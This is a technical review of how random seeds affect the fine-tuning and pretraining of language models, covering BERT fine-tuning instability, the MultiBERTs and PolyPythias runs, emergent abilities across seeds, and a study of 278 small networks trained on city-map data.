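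Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* that the training loss of a failed run stays close to $-\ln(1/2) \approx 0.69$, the loss of a model that gives both labels a probability of one half. Such a run has not even learned its training examples, so overfitting cannot explain the failure.

The immediate cause is vanishing gradients. A weight's gradient measures how a small change in that weight would affect the loss. Gradients are calculated from the output backwards, multiplying by a new factor at each layer, so if these factors are small, the lower layers get very small gradients. If each of 24 layers shrank the gradient by a fifth, for example, less than half a per cent would remain. In the failed run that Mosbach and colleagues examined, only the top layers had gradients of a useful size. The successful run also had small gradients for its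 first 70 updates, but they then grew and ended nearly a hundred times larger than in the failed run.

Failed runs get much worse at predicting hidden words, which fits earlier researchers' suspicion that these runs lose what BERT learned in pretraining. The loss looks like a result of the failure. When Mosbach and colleagues put the pretrained weights back into roughly the top ten layers, most of the ability returned. The top layers had kept changing during the failed runs, while the lower ones barely moved.

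### Oversized steps and too few of them

One reason runs get into this state is a missing line in the optimiser, the part of the program that turns gradients into weight changes. BERT's optimiser is a version of Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient $g_t$ and one of its square:

$$m_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad v_t = 0.999\,v_{t-1} + 0.001\,g_t^2$$

The weight then moves by $\eta\, m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$. Both averages start at zero, so at first they are too small, and $v_t$ takes much longer to catch up. Because $v_t$ is in the denominator, the steps come out too large. For a constant gradient, they are too large by a factor of

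$$\frac{1 - 0.9^t}{\sqrt{1 - 0.999^t}}$$

which is 3.2 at the first update, 6.5 at the tenth, 3.2 at the hundredth and 1.3 at the thousandth. Standard Adam divides this factor out, a step called bias correction. BERT's original code left it out, and several widely used libraries copied the omission.

This hardly matters on a large dataset. Three passes through MNLI take tens of thousands of updates, and the factor is close to 1 for nearly all of them, whereas three passes through RTE take fewer than 500. The usual recipe raises the learning rate gradually over the first tenth of training, but on RTE this ends after about 47 updates, when the steps are still 4.6 times too large. When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on RTE with 50 seeds and no bias correction, 48 per cent of the runs scored below 55 per cent, close to random guessing.

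Training for too few updates can also make results unstable. Mosbach and colleagues cut larger datasets down to 1,000 examples and trained 25 models on each. Many runs failed with the usual three passes, but the failures almost disappeared when the models were trained for as many updates as on the full data. On SciTail, a set of science questions, the standard deviation was 0.4 points with the full data, 17.9 with 1,000 examples and three passes, and 0.9 when the number of passes was raised to 71. Average accuracy still fell from 95.1 to 87.5 per cent, so having less data made the models less accurate but did not by itself make them unstable.

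### How far the remedies reduce the spread

Mosbach and colleagues recommend bias correction, a small learning rate and 20 passes through the data. They compared this recipe with the original, using 25 seeds for each.

| Dataset | Original recipe, mean | Original recipe, standard deviation | New recipe, mean | New recipe, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 | 4.5 | 67.3 | 2.7 |
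| MRPC | 84.0 | 3.9 | 90.3 | 0.8 |
| CoLA | 45.6 | 25.6 | 62.1 | 1.8 |

The improvement on RTE is larger than its standard deviations suggest. Always predicting the most common label scores 53 per cent on this dataset, so most runs under the original recipe must have failed. Failed runs get similar scores, which keeps the standard deviation low.

Zhang and colleagues kept bias correction on and also tested longer training and replacing the top few pretrained layers with random weights, each with 20 seeds. On RTE, the standard deviation fell from 2.5 points to 1.9 with longer training, 1.6 with the replaced layers and 1.3 with both. Using both changes also reduced the standard deviation from 4.2 to 0.5 on MNLI cut down to 1,000 examples, but on CoLA it rose from 1.5 to 2.3.

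Replacing the top layers' weights with random values gives each run millions of random starting values instead of the usual two thousand or so, yet results vary less between runs on most datasets. Zhang and colleagues think the pretrained top layers are too specialised in predicting hidden words. How random the starting weights are apparently matters less than whether training can make progress from them.

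The remedies work better for some models than for others. With bias correction, RoBERTa's standard deviation on RTE was still 12.1 points, but it fell to 1.4 after layer replacement. For ELECTRA, another relative of BERT, the standard deviation on CoLA was 20.4 points before layer replacement and 20.1 after.

### Failures and disagreements in newer experiments

In the published version of the five-seed study, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with ten seeds on six tasks from GLUE and six from SuperGLUE, its harder successor. Accuracy was fairly stable on most GLUE tasks, with standard deviations of 0.06 to 1.5 points, but on three SuperGLUE tasks the standard deviations were between 13 and 17 points.

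Failed runs probably explain much of this. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the mean was 83.05 per cent and the standard deviation 7.35. Nine runs near 85 and one near 62, which is about what a model scores by always answering "yes", would give almost exactly those figures. The five-seed version of the study reported a standard deviation of only 0.24 on BoolQ, so five runs can easily miss a failure that happens one time in ten.

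RTE is in both GLUE and SuperGLUE, but RoBERTa's standard deviation was 1.5 points on the GLUE version and 16.7 on the SuperGLUE version. The five-seed study found a similar contrast, and it used twice the learning rate for the SuperGLUE version. The higher rate may well have caused the contrast, given what Mosbach and colleagues found about large steps.

Bui and colleagues also measured how often two runs give the same answer. For runs $A$ and $B$ on $N$ questions, their measure is

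$$\mathrm{CON} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[y_t^A = y_t^B\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise. They average it over all 45 pairs of runs. A second version counts only answers that match and are correct. Accuracy can hide a great deal of disagreement: on ten yes-or-no questions, two models can each get six right and give the same answer to only two. Du and Nguyen, in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, had already criticised the standard deviation as too narrow a measure and compared it with six others.

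Two RoBERTa runs gave the same answer 92.9 per cent of the time on MRPC and 91.1 per cent on the GLUE version of RTE. These figures help show whether some runs were better at the task than others. If two runs disagree on a share $d$ of $N$ questions, and each answer varies independently of the others, accuracy should have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{d/2N}$. For MRPC, with 408 test pairs, the formula gives 0.93 points, and the measured value was 0.89. For RTE, with 277 pairs, it gives 1.27 points, and the measured value was 1.48. So most of the spread in accuracy is what we would expect if the runs were about equally good but differed on individual uncertain questions. On HANS, by contrast, whole blocks of answers changed together.

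Bui and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2, a newer model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it with LoRA, which keeps the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones, here about 2.3 million. On the SuperGLUE tasks where RoBERTa's accuracy had varied most, Llama's varied much less between runs, but its individual answers were not always more consistent. On the SuperGLUE version of RTE, the standard deviation of Llama's accuracy was 2.8 points, yet two runs gave different answers to 28 per cent of the questions.

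### What the remedies leave untested

All the scores from Mosbach and colleagues and from Zhang and colleagues come from held-out examples of the datasets the models were trained on, so they don't measure out-of-distribution performance. Mosbach and colleagues describe the remaining variation among successful runs as a difference in generalisation, because models with nearly the same training loss got different scores on the development set. But RTE's development set has only 278 pairs, so the remaining standard deviation of 2.7 points is about seven or eight answers. Some of that is likely to be test-set noise.

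Preventing failed runs would probably not remove the variation on HANS, because none of McCoy and colleagues' hundred runs failed. Those runs used the smaller version of BERT, which Mosbach and colleagues found to be stable, and all of MNLI, where Zhang and colleagues found that bias correction made no difference. Longer training could still change how a model treats unfamiliar sentences, even if it learned the familiar ones long before.

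In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) followed the 2020 advice to train for a long time with a small learning rate, and they tested on HANS. They fine-tuned OPT language models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on as few as 16 examples. Larger models did better on HANS's word-overlap sentences, but results still varied widely between runs. The runs used different training examples, so this variation does not come from seeds alone. In some runs, accuracy on HANS changed sharply partway through training. A sample of 50 HANS sentences was enough to tell good stopping points from bad ones.

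## Language models pretrained again from scratch

The BERT experiments described so far all started from weights that Google had pretrained once. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that results would vary more if every run had its own pretraining. Pretraining is the stage that takes the most computation, and doing it once for the smaller BERT took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained that model from scratch 25 times.

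### Twenty-five BERTs

Each of the 25 models had its own starting weights and its own data order. Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned each one five times on each of eight GLUE tasks, producing 125 fine-tuned models per task. They could then separate chance variation in pretraining from chance variation in fine-tuning by comparing models that shared a pretraining run with models that did not. Starting weights and data order changed together between pretraining runs, so the experiment cannot show which matters more.

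The table shows the share of test questions on which two models give the same answer. The models tested on HANS are the ones fine-tuned on MNLI.

| Test | Same pretraining run (%) | Different pretraining runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 97.1 | 95.6 |
| MRPC | 91.7 | 90.4 |
| RTE | 74.3 | 73.0 |
| MNLI | 93.6 | 90.1 |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2 | 88.1 |
| HANS, pairs where the shortcuts fail | 88.3 | 81.9 |

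A new pretraining run raises disagreement between models from 6.4 to 9.9 per cent on MNLI and from 11.7 to 18.1 per cent on the hard HANS pairs. Both are increases of about 55 per cent, although Sellam and colleagues stress that the pretraining run matters more on HANS than on the standard tests, which is true in percentage points. Models disagree more on HANS whatever the source of the randomness. McCoy and colleagues' conjecture was right, but nearly two thirds of the disagreement on the hard pairs is already there when two models share their pretrained weights.

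Accuracy on those pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining runs. That accuracy is averaged over all 15 templates on which a shortcut fails, so the range is not comparable with the 66-point range on subject-object swaps alone.

Pretraining had a clearer effect on Winogender, a test of gender bias. The test consists of 720 sentences about people in 60 occupations, and the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Sellam and colleagues kept each BERT's weights fixed and trained a small classifier on top, five times per BERT. Accuracy was steady at 62.6 per cent, give or take 1.2 points, but the correlation between a model's errors and the real share of men and women in each occupation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, where 0 means no relation.

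Some of that range comes from the classifiers, but most of the variation comes from pretraining. Sellam and colleagues averaged the five scores for each BERT, and these averages had a standard deviation of 0.11. When they averaged groups of five scores drawn at random, regardless of BERT, the standard deviation was only 0.05. The researchers then trained 25 new classifiers on each of five BERTs. Four of the five now looked more alike than before, but the fifth still differed, with a correlation of 0.57 against 0.37 for the BERT they compared it with. The BERT weights were fixed in this experiment, so fine-tuning could not override differences from pretraining, which probably makes the effect larger than it would be on a task like MNLI.

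The spread between pretraining runs is wide enough to hide the effect of a remedy for gender bias. Training each BERT for another 50,000 updates on text with the gendered pronouns swapped lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. But the treated models' correlations ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so someone comparing one untreated BERT with one treated BERT from a different pretraining run could easily have found more bias in the treated one.

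### Fifty Pythias

Unlike BERT, which fills in hidden words, the models behind today's chatbots predict the next word. Pythia is a family of next-word models that researchers use to study training, because all the data and many intermediate copies of the weights are public. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, making ten runs at each of five sizes: 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Every run made 143,000 updates on the same set of about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but had its own starting weights and data order.

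With two exceptions, runs of the same size ended with similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests of science and everyday knowledge. Accuracy also improved on the same timetable for every seed, starting after roughly 1,000 updates. Simple classifiers trained to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal activity worked about equally well for every seed. Van der Wal and his co-authors conclude that language modelling is "largely stable".

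The individual answers were much less stable. For these the study used Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance. If two models agree on a share $p_o$ of questions, and would agree on a share $p_e$ by luck, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Agreement with the original Pythia run peaked at about 0.7 after 1,000 updates, probably because all the models were still falling back on the same wrong answer. It then dropped to about 0.5 and stayed there. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25 per cent, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer only about 62 per cent of the time. Runs with nearly equal scores were getting different questions right.

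Scores for gender bias also varied a lot between the Pythia models. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests are too small and too poorly made to measure bias reliably. They may be right, but the BERT results on Winogender show that such variation can reflect real differences between models.

Both exceptions were at the largest size, in the runs with seeds 3 and 4. During training, their loss spiked, and their accuracy fell and did not fully recover. To find out when the problem began, the researchers computed statistics of the weights, such as their average size, at every saved step and fitted a model that sorts the steps into five stages. Stable runs passed through the stages in order. The two outliers entered the third stage too early, never reached the fourth, and returned to an earlier one. Around the collapse, the singular values of their weight matrices (which measure how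 strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions) first became more spread out and then abruptly much less so.

The weights looked abnormal long before the scores did, but they could be used to predict a run's final accuracy only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 updates, too late for a useful early warning. The very close fit that the study reports for the 410-million-parameter models also rests on ten runs, two of which are the outliers.

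*Straight to Zero* (2025) trained 111-million-parameter models five times per setting and reports almost no difference in final loss except at the highest learning rates, where the loss sometimes spiked and some models never caught up. Like the failed BERT runs on small datasets, these models were worse in a way that standard tests detect.

Most of the new Pythia runs change both the starting weights and the data order, but EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has also released 160-million-parameter runs that change only one of the two. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reran Pythia-160M with its original seed on fewer processors, but this did not reproduce the original model. Traits passed between the copy and the original only about as well as between models with different data orders.

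### How far apart the predictions are

Comparing answers ignores how confident a model is. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that two Pythias give to the next word. For models $A$ and $B$ in the same context, their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D(p_A \,\|\, p_B) = \sum_{w} p_A(w) \ln \frac{p_A(w)}{p_B(w)}$$

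where the sum runs over all possible next words $w$. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. If only two words are possible, and $A$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1 while $B$ gives each 0.5, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. The researchers averaged this over 4,662 positions in ordinary text, for every pair among five seeds at each size, and repeated it throughout training. The result has four phases:

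1. **Up to about update 16**, nothing much changes. All the models still give nearly every word the same probability.
2. **From 16 to 256**, the models quickly become more alike. They are learning how common each word is, and they mostly ignore the context.
3. **From 256 to 2,000**, they quickly move apart as they start to use the context.
4. **After 2,000**, they slowly become more alike again, and larger models do so faster. The smallest models hardly do so at all, and end about as far apart as they began.

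In the third phase, the models diverge even though the loss keeps falling. This can happen when models learn the same things in a different order. Suppose two models have learned only word frequencies. They make the same poor predictions, so the divergence between them is zero. Then one learns that "Tower" follows "Eiffel", and the other learns that "Gate" follows "Golden". Both have improved, but their predictions now differ after both words. If each later learns the pair that the other has learned, their predictions converge again.

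This is consistent with the finding that the seeds differ most on rare words and on content words, such as nouns and verbs. On rare words, the models differed more after training than before. Small models may lack the capacity to learn all the rare facts, so each learns a different selection, though Fehlauer and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Fehlauer and colleagues note that the last phase begins when the models start to make better use of distant context, and suggest that this ability stabilises training. But the learning rate also stops rising at around update 2,000, which they acknowledge could affect the phases. The evidence that larger models reconverge is stronger. The five seeds they used include seed 3, whose run at 410 million parameters failed. That run appears in four of the ten pairs at that size, and probably made the largest models look less alike than successful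 runs would.

The agreement between answers could stay flat after 10,000 updates even as the models' probabilities moved closer together, because two models' top choices can still differ wherever several options are nearly tied. The remaining differences are also large enough to be useful, since averaging the predictions of several runs gives a lower loss than one run alone. *Pre-training under infinite compute* found that varying either the starting weights or the data order was enough to get most of this benefit.

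### Sudden jumps and the odds of success

Language models usually improve smoothly as they get larger, but some abilities, called emergent capabilities, seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. The evidence for this usually comes from one training run per size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) examined how performance changes with size when there are hundreds of runs per size.

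In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add, using sums of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40-digit sums. Extra symbols marked the position of each digit, and the networks wrote the answer from the last digit to the first, which makes carrying easier. The researchers trained 200 networks at each size. In one series, they kept six layers and varied the number of attention heads per layer from one to twelve. Attention heads are parallel components that draw information from earlier symbols. In the other series, they kept eight heads and varied the number of layers from one to twelve. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right, and a run counted as successful if the network got more than 20 per cent of the 40-digit sums right.

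No run succeeded at the smallest sizes. From two heads or three layers upwards, the runs split into two clusters, one that solved many of the long sums and one that solved hardly any. As the networks grew, the proportion of successful runs and their accuracy both rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success at one size, because successes began to outnumber failures there.

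In an invented example with ten seeds at three sizes, a successful run always scores 80 per cent and a failed one always scores 0.

| Size | Scores of the ten runs (%) | Successful runs | Mean (%) | Most common score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0, 0, 0, 0, 80, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Medium | 80, 0, 0, 80, 0, 0, 80, 0, 80, 0 | 4 | 32 | 0 |
| Large | 80, 80, 0, 80, 80, 0, 80, 80, 0, 80 | 7 | 56 | 80 |

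The chance of success and the mean score both rise by the same amount at each step, so nothing special happens at any of the three sizes. Suppose a researcher trains only one model per size. With probability 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 38 per cent, the scores are 0, 0 and 80, and the ability seems to emerge in the large model. With probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7, or about 25 per cent, they are 0, 80 and 80, and it seems to emerge in the medium one. There is also an 18 per cent chance that a larger model scores worse than a smaller one.

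Using the same seed at every size does not help, because a seed that gives a small network lucky starting weights gives a larger network unrelated ones. In a second task, counting from one number to another, Zhao and colleagues picked out two of their 250 seeds, one that produced a sudden jump as size increased and another that produced an almost straight line.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with the loss on the worst digit of each answer, which changes smoothly as a network improves. In this task, then, the runs differ in kind. The researchers were testing an older objection to emergence, which is that strict scoring makes a small improvement look like a sudden jump. For example, if a network gets each of 40 digits right 95 per cent of the time, independently, it gets the whole answer right only 13 per cent of the time, but at 99 per cent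 per digit it gets the whole answer right 67 per cent of the time.

Networks still need a minimum size to generalise to longer inputs, but that minimum is well below the size at which a single run would probably show the ability. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers in any run. One-layer networks learned to count almost perfectly up to the training length of 30, but all of them failed at length 60.

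Over part of the range of widths, average accuracy fell as networks got wider. This was entirely because wider networks were less likely to succeed; among successful runs, accuracy kept rising with width. A researcher with few runs would probably misread this curve.

### Clusters in language tasks

Repeating full pretraining hundreds of times takes too much compute for realistic language models. Zhao and colleagues instead took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and trained the models on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. With 10 per cent exam questions, runs of the model with half a billion parameters formed two clusters, one scoring near 0 per cent and the other 25 per cent or above. With the same mixture, the version with 1.5 billion parameters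 had no cluster near 0 per cent.

With four options, guessing scores 25 per cent, so a score near 0 means that the model did not produce a valid answer letter. The clusters therefore mainly separate runs that relearned the answer format from runs that did not. They are also limited as evidence because all the runs shared most of their pretrained weights.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the same effect in the Pythia runs, which were each pretrained separately. One task was to complete a repeated string of numbers. Some seeds never learned it at the smaller sizes, but all ten did at 160 and 410 million parameters. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run and earlier on average in larger models. Its appearance coincided with a change in what certain attention heads attended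 to. When the researchers copied the new attention patterns of 16 heads into the last model saved before the jump, that model gained most of the ability.

"Learned" here means answering a single prompt correctly. Size made success more likely, but when Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts of the same kind, only seven of the ten largest models answered all of them correctly.

Greater size had a different effect on question formation, where a network can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks per setting and tested them on sentences where the two rules give different answers. With three layers, most networks scored around 70 per cent, so they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100 per cent and some scored 0. The larger networks each followed one rule more consistently, so results differed more between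 seeds.

Both clusters here had learned a complete rule that fit every question in the training data, whereas in addition the lower cluster had failed to learn something that the upper cluster had learned. Training also included copying statements, and the networks were more likely to learn the correct rule if they copied sentences with clauses nested in the middle. But even when all the copied sentences were of this kind, some seeds led to the wrong rule.

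### Models with billions of parameters

The most informative published experiment on larger models comes from Meta. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The runs used the same data order and differed only in their starting weights. The table compares the spread in the finished models' scores with the sampling error expected from the number of questions in each benchmark.

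| Test | Questions | Mean score (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Sampling error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 4.09 |

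The spread across seeds is smaller than the sampling error on all of these tests. This can happen because all ten models answer the same questions, so part of the test-set noise doesn't show up in the spread. The ten runs therefore look about equally good on standard tests, and the larger spreads on HumanEval and COPA are due in large part to how few questions those tests have.

Other studies have repeated fewer runs or used smaller models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters three times and got average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found that accuracy varied greatly on most tests across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data order fixed, though HellaSwag was again fairly steady. Cost is the usual reason for not doing more.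 *ReScraper* (2026) measured seed variance only for its smallest model, with 400 million parameters, and describes this as common practice.

Healthy runs at every size tested end with similar loss and similar scores on large benchmarks, and there is little reason to expect these averages to vary more between runs of the much larger models now in use. Instability is harder to extrapolate. The only two unstable runs among the fifty Pythias were at the largest size, but two cases are too few to show a trend.

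The evidence on behaviour is mixed. Larger models learned the repetition task more reliably, and their predictions grew more alike. The same should hold for other abilities that the training data clearly rewards and that are well within a model's reach. It is less certain where the data fits several rules. A broader training set will rule out some of the wrong rules, but the question-formation networks suggest that extra size alone does not determine which of the remaining rules a model learns. Madaan and colleagues did not test their ten models for this, so the small standard deviations do not show whether the models learned the same rules, just as similar MNLI scores did not show this for BERT.

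Very large models also have abilities that they can only just learn, and for those a single run may be a poor guide to what the training procedure usually produces. A possible example comes from Madaan and colleagues, whose ten models were still close to guessing on the usual form of MMLU when training ended at 210 billion tokens. A larger model, with 13 billion parameters, improved suddenly at around 800 billion tokens. They report only one run of this larger model, so it is not known whether another seed would have improved at the same point or much later.

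## A study of 278 models with nearly equal pretraining loss

Ten Pythias of each size are enough to show that pretraining usually goes as expected, but too few to show how often it produces a model that fine-tunes unusually well. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (November 2026), Fuming Yang and Core Francisco Park used a network of about 1.5 million parameters, small enough to pretrain 278 times. The runs differed only in the seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. Their final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of each other. After identical fine-tuning, the best run got 50 per cent of the out-of-distribution questions right and the worst got 7 per cent.

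### A world of cities

The training data describes a world of 5,175 cities, which Park introduced in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026). 5,075 are real cities with more than 100,000 people, and 100 are invented ones in the middle of the Atlantic. Each city has a position on a flat map, but the text refers to it only by a random number. The network is trained on seven kinds of geometric statement, including distances and angles. One such statement is that the distance between cities 865 and 4879 is 769, where one unit is a tenth of a degree. Half of the training examples also introduce up to four temporary cities and give their coordinates. The coordinates of the permanent cities never appear, so the network has to infer them from how the cities relate to each other.

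The network forms something like a map of the cities. When it processes a city's number, each layer produces a list of numbers, which is the network's internal representation of that city. Yang and Park used linear regression to recover the cities' coordinates from the fifth of the six layers. The maps looked very different from seed to seed. They formed early in pretraining and then changed little, as Park had already found in networks trained on one kind of statement.

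Fine-tuning trained the network to give the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. The researchers divided the cities into two groups, the Americas and the rest of the world, and took all four cities in each fine-tuning example from the same group. The out-of-distribution test mixed the groups, for instance with one line in South America and the other in Asia. Answers within 10 degrees counted as correct, so random guessing would score about 6 per cent, and always giving the most common angle would score 10 per cent.

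Suppose a network has stored the Americas correctly except that they are turned by 30 degrees relative to everything else. The angle between two lines in the Americas is still right because both lines turn together, but if only one line is in the Americas, the answer is wrong by 30 degrees. No fine-tuning example would reveal this error, so the fine-tuning data leaves the answers to mixed questions underspecified. Pretraining included statements linking the two groups, so every network was trained on enough information to put all the cities on one map.

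### Most runs did badly

Yang and Park counted a run as generalising if it scored above 20.5 per cent. Of the 278 runs, 216 scored no higher than that. Another 47 scored between 20.5 and 30 per cent, 12 between 30 and 40, and 3 scored 40 or more. Yang and Park rate the 15 runs in the last two groups as good or better. Most runs were much closer together than the full range would imply. In a random sample of 43 runs, each fine-tuned ten times, the standard deviation between pretraining runs was only 3.6 points.

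These are the highest scores each run reached during fine-tuning, and many fell afterwards. One run that peaked among the top three finished at no more than 23 per cent.

The runs differed less on familiar questions, where median accuracy was 89 per cent. Runs that did better on these also tended to do better on the mixed questions (correlation 0.51), so some of the spread may reflect how well each run learned the fine-tuning task. But that correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variance, and even the weak group did well on the familiar questions.

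Runs with lower pretraining loss generalised somewhat better, with a correlation of −0.41, but low loss was little help in finding the good ones. Of the 27 runs with the lowest loss, 2 were good, or 7 per cent, compared with 5 per cent of all runs. To remove the remaining differences in loss, the researchers took saved copies of 266 runs from the point where each one's loss on held-out text first reached 0.96, and fine-tuned them for half the usual time. Scores still ranged from 8 to 45 per cent, and the runs that scored well when finished were mostly ahead already, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two sets of scores.

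Larger models with equal pretraining loss can also differ in test accuracy. *Nexus* (2026) compares two optimisers on models with 1 billion parameters. Both reached a pretraining loss of 1.818, but average accuracy on later tests was 22.4 per cent with one and 24.1 per cent with the other. However, the optimiser caused that gap, as the standard deviation across three runs with the same optimiser and data order was only about half a point.

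Yang and Park looked for a better way to pick out good runs before fine-tuning. Summaries of a map's geometry, such as how accurately linear regression could recover the coordinates, had almost no relation to the outcome. The best predictor was how well linear regression could read the answer to a fine-tuning question from the pretrained network's internal state, even though the network could not yet produce that answer. Of the 27 runs that did best on this measure, 7 were good. That is nearly five times the base rate, but the measure missed 8 of the 15 good runs.

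### How much the fine-tuning seed matters

Each score in the main comparison comes from a single fine-tuning run, so luck in fine-tuning contributes to the spread. To measure its contribution, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with different seeds. If $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation between pretraining runs and $\sigma_f$ the standard deviation between fine-tuning runs that start from the same pretrained network, the share of variance due to pretraining is

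$$\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

With seven pretrained networks and 14 fine-tuning seeds for each, the share was 89.9 per cent. But the researchers chose those seven to cover the whole range from best to worst, which makes $\sigma_p$ larger than in a random sample. In the random sample of 43 networks, $\sigma_p$ was 3.6 points, $\sigma_f$ was 2.1 points, and the share was 73.6 per cent, which is the better estimate for an ordinary run.

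Chance differences between fine-tuning runs mattered most for the middling networks. The two best of the seven never scored below 31 per cent, and the two worst never reached 10 per cent. One in between scored anywhere from 9 to 31 per cent, so a single fine-tuning run could have put it in almost any group.

Pretraining seems to matter more here than it did for BERT, where most of the disagreement on the hard HANS pairs appeared even between models with the same pretrained weights. The two figures measure different things, so they can't be compared directly. The difference may arise because fine-tuning BERT adds a classifier with random weights, whereas fine-tuning this network keeps the existing output layer and adds no new weights.

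### Crossing starting weights with data orders

Dodge and colleagues had crossed starting weights with data orders in fine-tuning. Yang and Park did the same for pretraining. They took ten seeds from across the range of scores, combined each seed's starting weights with the data order of every other seed, and did a full pretraining run for each combination. This added 90 networks to the ten originals.

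Neither the starting weights nor the data order alone explained why some seeds scored well. Across the ten seeds, a seed's original score had a correlation of −0.12 with the average score of its starting weights under the other nine data orders, and 0.02 with the average score of its data order under the other nine sets of starting weights. The best seed originally scored about 41 per cent, but its starting weights averaged 15 per cent with other data orders, and its data order averaged 18 per cent with other starting weights.

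The two best new combinations each scored higher than both of the seeds they came from. The best scored 36 per cent, from seeds that had scored 30 and 25, and the second best scored 35, from seeds that had scored 13 and 30. Of the 90 new combinations, 14 (16 per cent) scored above 20.5 per cent, compared with 22 per cent of the original 278 networks. Recombining the parts of known seeds was therefore no better than drawing a new seed.

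The researchers interpret the grid as evidence that starting weights and data order interact. This is plausible, but each cell contains a single pretraining run, so the grid, like that of Dodge and colleagues, cannot separate an interaction from other sources of chance such as GPU rounding. With only ten seeds, the correlation estimates are also imprecise, and both figures are compatible with true values of 0.5. The grid does rule out the simplest explanation, that one of the two factors largely decides the outcome.

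### Supplying the true map

The differences in maps and scores could both have some other cause, so the researchers changed the maps directly. They first gave the network the correct map. During both pretraining and fine-tuning, a small trainable layer turned each city's true coordinates into 128 numbers, which the network added to its internal state at the end of the city's number. The network received these 128 numbers again at every layer after the first.

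Networks given each city's coordinates averaged 90 per cent on mixed questions, across six pretraining seeds with four fine-tuning seeds each. Networks without the coordinates averaged 17 per cent. As a control, the researchers shuffled the coordinates so that each city always came with another city's position. Networks trained this way also averaged 17 per cent on mixed questions, although they got 87 per cent of the familiar ones right. When the researchers removed the coordinates at test time from networks trained with the true ones, accuracy fell to chance or below, so those networks had been relying on them.

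This shows that a network with a correct map can learn the angle task from examples within each group and apply it across groups, but not that the 278 original runs differed because of their maps. The experiment also used somewhat different pretraining tasks and settings, so the original runs could not have been expected to approach the 90 per cent.

### Copying a good run's map

The next experiment transferred a map from one run to another. The researchers took a run that generalised well, the teacher, and trained a weak run to imitate its fifth layer. They did this by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

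$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left\lVert h_5(x;\theta) - h_5(x;\theta_{\text{teacher}})\right\rVert^2$$

Here $h_5(x;\theta)$ is the list of numbers that a network with weights $\theta$ produces at its fifth layer for input $x$, and $\lambda$, usually 2, sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two networks represent every input identically. The weak run trained with this penalty for a while and was then fine-tuned with the penalty still in place.

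For comparison, the researchers trained the same weak runs to imitate only the teacher's outputs, which were its probabilities for the next character. The text, number of steps and fine-tuning procedure were the same. The third network in the table had not been trained on any statement linking the Americas to the rest of the world, so little in its pretraining would have led it to put both on one map.

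| Training before and during fine-tuning | Weak run 1 (%) | Weak run 2 (%) | Run without linking statements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 9.6 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| Copying outputs | 7.3 | 7.3 | 7.8 |
| Copying outputs, penalty five times as strong | 11.0 | 10.4 | not tested |
| Copying the fifth layer | 28.0 | 27.1 | 32.0 |

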